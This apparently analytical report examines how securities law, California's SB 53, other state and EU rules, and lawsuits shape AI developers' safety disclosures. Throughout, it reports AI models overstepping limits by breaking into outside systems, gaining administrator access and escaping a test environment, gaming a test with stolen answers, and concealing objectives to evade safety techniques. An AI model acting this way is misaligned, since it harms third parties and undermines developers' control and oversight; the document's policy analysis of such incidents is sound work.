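Three developers admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Of the three, only Meta was publicly listed at the time, and it disclosed the least. Two of the five late or missing safety documents of 2025 also belonged to listed companies, Google and Meta. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to doubt that AI developers disclose little because they are private.

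A listing changes what the law requires of a company and gives many more shareholders the right to sue if the company misleads them. How much safety information this produces depends on whether a danger to the public also threatens the shareholders' investment.

### What securities law requires

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks of buying them. These "risk factors" appear in the prospectus, the document investors receive before an IPO, and then in every annual report.

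A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 also makes listed companies report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The SEC wrote the rule for victims of incidents like the break-ins of 2026, defining an incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's own information systems or the data on them. If a developer's model broke into a hospital chain's network, the chain might have to file a report, but the developer probably would not.

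Federal law also forbids anyone selling securities to mislead buyers about a material fact, whether or not the company is listed. Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, raised more than $700 million from private investors while making false claims about its technology. The SEC charged it with fraud in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. OpenAI would therefore risk fraud charges if it lied to its investors about its safety tests, even though it is private, but the law on investor fraud does little to protect anyone else.

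In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the SEC's main antifraud rule over something a company left out, unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The law is stricter about a prospectus, where leaving out a required fact can be enough for a suit.

A listed company can also be sued for describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. It told the public only in October, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw. In the meantime, its parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let much of the case go ahead, and Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million. Its silence did cost it money, but the settlement came six years after the discovery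 and equaled about 0.02% of Alphabet's market value at the time.

### When a danger matters to investors

The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. As a developer becomes more valuable, the same amount of damage matters less to its shareholders, so an incident can seriously harm people without being material. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so an incident that cost it $1 billion would reduce its value by about 0.06%. The same loss would be 20% of the value of a $5 billion company.

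Small changes in the chance of a catastrophe are even easier for investors to ignore. In the earlier example, publishing a summary cut the chance of a $100 billion epidemic by one in 10,000, which was worth $10 million to outsiders. Even if Anthropic had to pay for the whole epidemic, that $10 million would be about 0.0006% of its value. Anthropic's shareholders also have limited liability, so if a model caused $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least $8.25 trillion of it.

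Even an unlikely event or a small misstatement can be material. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that courts should weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. A 1% chance of an event that would make Anthropic's shares worthless has an expected cost to shareholders of $17.5 billion, and a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The SEC's staff also warned in 1999 against relying on a simple threshold such as 5%, because a small misstatement can matter if it hides a violation of the law or a change in the company's fortunes.

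A break-in that costs a developer almost nothing directly could therefore still be material. If it convinced businesses that they could not trust the developer's models to work unsupervised, and investors cut their estimate of all future profits by 5%, a company worth $1.75 trillion would lose $87.5 billion in value. Whether a break-in is material thus depends largely on how customers react, which the developer's lawyers have to guess when they decide whether to report it.

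Securities law is thus fairly good at getting companies to give general warnings about catastrophes that could ruin them, but much worse at getting them to disclose the individual test results and near misses that would help outsiders judge how likely a catastrophe is.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, ran to 69,800 words. Meta's ran to 15,600 words when it went public, and those of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400, according to the chart accompanying *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

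Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got round them before, and said its most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also admitted its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

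Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

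The public knew most of this already. Anthropic had published its first account of the break-ins in July, almost three months before the prospectus, and a much more damaging assessment in September. The passage that Mills describes is milder than that assessment. The voluntary reports are a better source for understanding the break-ins than the legally required prospectus.

A listing probably would not have made Anthropic disclose the incidents any sooner, either. Anthropic took months to find the earliest ones and could not have reported them before then. Even the most serious case it found in July exposed only several hundred rows of data, which a listed company of its size could easily have called immaterial.

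The prospectus revealed far more about money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, works out from it that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, that its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and that it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. The filing also describes a strategy that matters for safety. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

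Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its filing. In its main sentence on existential risk, the company begins by saying that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, without saying whether its management shares them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere. Nolan notes that he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

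Still, a warning in a prospectus has a legal weight that a blog post lacks. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, points out that talk of existential risk had long been useful to Anthropic as marketing, whereas the company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. But liability mostly encourages a company to list every danger it can think of, because investors who lose money will find it hard to sue over a risk the company described. A long list of risk factors is therefore evidence of legal caution as well as candour.

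The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes in its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Accountants audit the financial statements, but nobody has to audit what a company writes about its models.

### The people a prospectus leaves out

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and checked which ones the filing omits. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do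 to everyone else.

Some of his examples are weak. It isn't obvious that Anthropic should disclose the cases of a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged families or a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic text for another developer's chatbot. But his main point is sound, and it is consistent with how materiality is calculated. A prospectus can satisfy securities law and still leave out harms to third parties.

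Anthropic does have a duty to people other than its shareholders because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served that purpose and those people. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results. The duty comes from the company's legal form, so it does not depend on the listing.

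A listing might even make Anthropic less forthcoming. The company warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". As a private company, it had relatively few investors who could sue. Now anyone who buys shares before the price falls can search its system cards and incident reports for a sentence that looks misleading in hindsight. A cautious lawyer might cut frank passages, including tentative early accounts like those Anthropic published in July and later had to correct. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks, too short a time to see whether this will happen.

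### SpaceX, xAI and OpenAI

xAI reached the stock market as part of SpaceX, so the law asks what matters to investors in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. A safety problem in xAI's Grok models has to be serious by the standards of that whole business before SpaceX must report it. Google's models are in the same position inside Alphabet.

SpaceX's filing revealed the terms of a contract that Anthropic, which was still private, had not disclosed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for investors before Anthropic's own filing, reports that under this contract Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for the exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The contract runs until May 2029. Computing power is one of the things developers are most secretive about, and here a listing forced out a figure that voluntary reporting had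 not. SpaceX had to disclose the contract because $15 billion a year is a lot of revenue, but a similar reason would not make a company publish a failed safety test.

OpenAI has said that some things are "likely easier as a private company", but the remark is too vague to show that secrecy is one of them. OpenAI may have meant that a private company can spend heavily for years without explaining each quarter's losses to the market. Sam Altman has given safety as a reason for delaying the listing, so OpenAI's leaders evidently think a private company has more freedom to deal with safety problems, or at least want others to think so.

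### Transparency scores by type of ownership

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough comparison of listed and private developers. Of the 13 companies it scored, the five that were listed at the time averaged 46.4 out of 100, and the eight private ones averaged 37.1. The difference is entirely due to IBM, which scored 95. The other four listed companies averaged 34.3, slightly less than the private ones.

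With so few companies, even the larger gap could easily be due to chance. Randomly splitting the 13 scores into groups of five and eight would produce a difference in averages at least that large about half the time. The sample is also not random. Five of the seven companies that refused outright to take part were listed (Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia). Many of the index's questions concern matters such as data and energy use rather than safety. The scores rule out the idea that every listed developer is open and every private one secretive, but they cannot detect a modest effect in either direction.

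Who a company sells to makes a much bigger difference. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were more transparent than those that sold to consumers or to both. The four business-focused companies averaged 68, and the other nine averaged about 29. The table shows the average scores by both ownership and customer type.

| | Listed | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly business customers | 67.0 (IBM, Amazon) | 69.0 (AI21 Labs, Writer) |
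| Consumers, or both | 32.7 (Google, Meta, Alibaba) | 26.5 (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |

Among companies with similar customers, ownership makes little difference. These groups are also tiny, and one company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, not industry-wide pressure.

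Business customers may be a more promising source of pressure to disclose than shareholders, because they can ask for particular facts before signing a contract. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes models that act against instructions as an operational risk, which grows as companies give the models access to real systems. The analyst expects the harm to Anthropic to include lawsuits, slower adoption and lost trust among businesses. That would give Anthropic a reason to answer its customers' questions, though perhaps only in private.

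### Pressure from investors

In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee city workers' pensions, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine warned that a catastrophic incident after the listing could severely damage the share price, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *纽约主计长因安全问题敦促Anthropic暂缓IPO计划* (2026). SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution over the listing.

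Anthropic went ahead about five weeks later. The city had little leverage, since it held less than $10 million of Anthropic through private markets, according to *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* from the Chinese site 华尔街见闻. Even a large shareholder would struggle to make Anthropic change course, because a company controlled by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust generally chooses most of the board.

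Pension funds had objected instead to reports that SpaceX's management would have extraordinary control over the company. In May, the NYC Comptroller (2026) announced a joint letter on the issue with New York State's comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund. Together they represented more than $1 trillion in assets. Investors who fear having no say over a company usually complain about voting rights first, and without those rights they have little chance of making it disclose more about safety.

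Shareholders of listed companies can also publicly ask for information by proposing resolutions. In 2024 more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, and such resolutions are usually only advisory even if they pass.

Shareholders who dislike a company's safety record can also sell, and if enough of them do, the falling share price gives managers a reason to improve safety. There is good evidence that prices drop when an AI company seems to be falling behind. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Microsoft had shown off an AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably worried about competition. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's value on prediction markets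 fell by about 4% after disappointing revenue in the third quarter of 2026. AI shares also fell in December on a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

Evidence that share prices react to news of danger is much harder to find. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a poor test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. Meta did, but a company that large can gain or lose tens of billions of dollars in market value on an ordinary day, which would hide the effect of a minor break-in. Anthropic's record IPO is also inconclusive. Investors bought the shares after reading that AI might destroy humanity, but the company had been saying so for years, and the price may already have reflected it.

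If share prices respond mainly to growth and competition, a listing could work against safety. Anthropic told investors that its success depends on building the most capable models, and that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mills notes that shareholders who want the company to beat its rivals could add to the pressure to build such models. A listed developer that delayed a model to finish safety tests would have to explain the lost revenue in its next quarterly report, but might never have to publish the test results.

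## What the first AI disclosure laws have produced

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers, publicly traded or not, to publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risks when they release a model. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before similar laws in New York and Illinois, so nearly all the American evidence on what a legal duty adds to voluntary reports comes from its first eleven months. That evidence is rather disappointing for supporters of mandatory disclosure. The law turned some promises into obligations, but it arguably did not require a report on the year's best-known AI incident.

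### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and still avoid those duties.

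A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The law does not set the thresholds itself. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

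The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics complained the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

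When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a product page would probably include. Neither has to publish anything about a model it uses only internally.

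Developers give the state two kinds of information in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law only requires the office's report form to cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use.

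The public cannot obtain these documents through a records request. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law gives no similar permission for the summaries on internal deployment. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because those summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

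Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than undisclosed redaction because readers know that something is missing. But they cannot tell whether the missing information would have changed their conclusions, whereas METR's reviewers could because they read Anthropic's internal report.

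The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The sum is trivial for the largest companies. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the developer in the earlier example, which saved $2 million by hiding a result, even if the state caught every case.

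### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

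The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A network engineer who noticed a test model sending traffic to the open internet might not be covered. An older state law would still protect the engineer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of the law, not for reporting something dangerous but legal. Employees who go to journalists are not protected.

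### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York and Illinois laws follow California's closely. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk notes that the amended version creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. New York may therefore end up with more specialized staff than California.

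Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider range of risks and harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Under the code, developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risks. The European public may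 therefore see far less than the regulator does.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
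| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Annual audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Some employees | None | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

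### What developers have published under the law

Most of the companies SB 53 covers had already published a framework before it took effect, so the law could add few new documents. Its clearest effect is on when companies must publish. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 six weeks before publishing its model card, and Google said a public version of Gemini did not need one yet because it was experimental. A large developer that did either in 2026 with a model above the threshold would break the law, which requires a summary of test results on release and makes no exception for publicly available models that the developer calls experimental.

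The most visible new document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets no thresholds. The law therefore seems to have led Anthropic to disclose, or at least gather in one place, some information that the voluntary policy left out.

A drawback of keeping two documents is that a developer could put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one and change them without risking a penalty. The duties to follow a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days apply to the framework a company publishes under SB 53. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, but a promise that was sincere when made is probably not misleading if the company later drops it.

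The Future of Life Institute found in its most recent AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes may predate SB 53. Anthropic had said that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but the law can do so only for commitments in the binding document.

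It is harder to tell whether the documents have become fuller or more formulaic. Scoring for the 2025 transparency index ended before SB 53 took effect, so the index can serve only as a baseline. The law now requires developers to cover topics they might have skipped, but it also gives them a motive to write their frameworks vaguely, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework.

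### The first alleged violation

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. The group treats the Preparedness Framework, which began as a voluntary policy, as the framework that SB 53 makes binding, so OpenAI does not seem to have separated the two as Anthropic did.

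OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project answered that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Fortune reported that Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a developer can choose its own plan and change it when it likes.

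OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, applied it and explained what it meant in the same document that announced the result. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had kept its promise. A representative of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

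Nobody outside the state government knows whether developers have reported any critical safety incidents. The emergency services office (Cal OES) accepts reports through an online portal, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the reports. Since only a few companies are covered, the summary may have to be very general to avoid identifying them.

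### Why the July attack arguably did not count

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's SB 53 may not have required the company to report the attack to the state, though many people assumed it did. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack does not clearly fit any of them.

The law covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models in July, but as far as anyone knows, nobody stole their weights and nobody was hurt.

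A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack was the right type of event, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage under the law.

That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which need no injury or damage. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and Arnold and Llerena find it unclear whether each part of this definition was met. OpenAI's models got round their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This could be deception, or the models could simply have been using every available means to finish the task. OpenAI did not say in its first statement whether the models tried to hide what they were doing, which would help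 in deciding between the two.

The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether a model would deceive the company, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

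Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could argue that the incident does meet it, because the condition concerns future risk, and models escaping a closed environment and breaking into a real company is considerable evidence of that risk. But the developer judges this first, and it can decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

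Under this definition, a developer therefore has to settle difficult questions before it must report an incident, even though the report is supposed to help others settle them. Arnold and Llerena would count theft of a model or loss of control as an incident even if it hurt nobody. They would also include unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They argue that a broad definition would add little burden because a report needs only a date and a short description.

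The European code comes closer to this. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, as a separate kind of incident with a five-day deadline. The July attack would fit that description much more easily than California's, although an unreleased model carried out part of it, which might complicate matters.

### OpenAI's request to extend the law

In August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections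 throughout a model's development.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers it. A duty to monitor would close this gap. Anthropic did not discover its earliest break-in of 2026 for months. If one of its break-ins had met the law's definition of an incident, Anthropic could have complied by reporting it within 15 days of reading the transcripts, however late that was.

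OpenAI defines an incident narrowly. Its definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably the case in which one of Anthropic's models accessed a database containing real data. It would probably not cover Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a software project, because the attempt did not target confidential information. It also would not cover the near misses in May and early July, when OpenAI's own models misbehaved inside the company, because no third party was involved. Those episodes might have given warning of the Hugging Face attack.

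The request does not appear to have changed the law by early December 2026. OpenAI published it on 21 August, ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time for an amendment. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was meaningful but not the last word. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake. In November the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

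SB 53 provides no easy way to correct its rules either. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The emergency services office may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of the state's, but the law does not expressly let it redefine "critical safety incident".

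### What the attorney general's investigation brought out

Bonta was better prepared to act on AI than one might expect from the text of SB 53. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

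The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's first public statement had left this unclear. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

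The figure of 80 gives a rare, rough idea of how much a developer leaves out of its public reports. By the end of August, OpenAI had described perhaps half a dozen episodes. If both counts use similar definitions, the public had heard about fewer than one in ten. The definitions may well differ, since a loss of control could be anything from an attack on a hospital to a script that ran too long, and some of the 80 may have happened after August. The complaint also presents only one side's case. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

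Still, the spokesman's reported statement did not dispute the number. The number came from an investigation that California could have opened without SB 53, not from a voluntary or required report. The title page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other laws, so the state could use parts of SB 53 in the case, such as its ban on misleading statements about safety. If all 80 incidents had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would have been about $80 million, or 14 hours of revenue.

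The investigation is only limited evidence that legal compulsion works. Bonta opened it because of an attack that the victim had made public, so it doesn't show that the state would find incidents nobody outside the company had noticed. OpenAI also resisted. State lawyers complained that it had answered their subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more openness from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

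### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support one. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have much of the access METR has at Anthropic, but would not need the company's consent. According to CSIS, the White House has wanted a light federal law that replaces the states' rules. In June it chose a voluntary scheme for testing models before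 release.

### Drafting faults and deeper limits

Much of the disappointment with SB 53 comes from choices that legislators could reverse. They could define incidents to include those that cause no death or injury, protect every employee and contractor who reports a danger, and tie the maximum penalty to revenue, as the European Union does. Illinois legislation already includes shorter deadlines, audits and higher penalties for repeat violations. California's requirements are weak because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stronger first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed SB 53 only after Wiener had softened it. The law's weaknesses are therefore poor evidence that disclosure laws in general do not work.

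Better drafting would leave some problems unsolved. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and even if the law required monitoring, the state would struggle to tell careful monitoring from a token effort. Legislators also let developers write their own frameworks because experts had not agreed on safe thresholds. Until they agree, a law can require a company to follow its framework but cannot ensure that the framework is adequate.

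When a law requires companies to submit reports that would be useful to attackers, officials have to keep many of them confidential. The public must then trust those officials to read the reports and act on them.

The courts may also limit what future laws can require, Transformer reports, if xAI wins its challenge to California's training-data law.

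## What voluntary and required reporting did in other industries

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show whether required reports make companies safer. Self-driving cars, chemicals, aviation, mining and clinical trials have longer records. In these industries, voluntary reporting worked best when it let individuals admit their own mistakes in confidence, and worked poorly for getting companies to disclose theirs. Legal requirements generally revealed more, but companies and universities widely ignored one that nobody enforced.

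### Self-driving cars

From 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, encouraged developers of self-driving cars to publish "voluntary safety self-assessments" on twelve topics, such as cybersecurity and how a car behaves after a crash. Like an early system card, an assessment contained whatever the company chose to include, and it did not need NHTSA's approval. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the death, asked NHTSA in 2019 to make the assessments mandatory, but NHTSA left them voluntary.

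NHTSA was stricter about crashes. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, to report certain crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* explains that a company must report a crash if the system was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

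NHTSA says that before the order, its sources of timely crash reports were "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers". A year after issuing the order, the agency published a list of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. Under California's AI law, by contrast, the public will wait a year for an anonymized summary of incidents.

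The crash figures can't show which cars are safest, because they aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars drove. They also make companies that detect more of their crashes look worse. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas another carmaker may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential, and Tesla has routinely done so.

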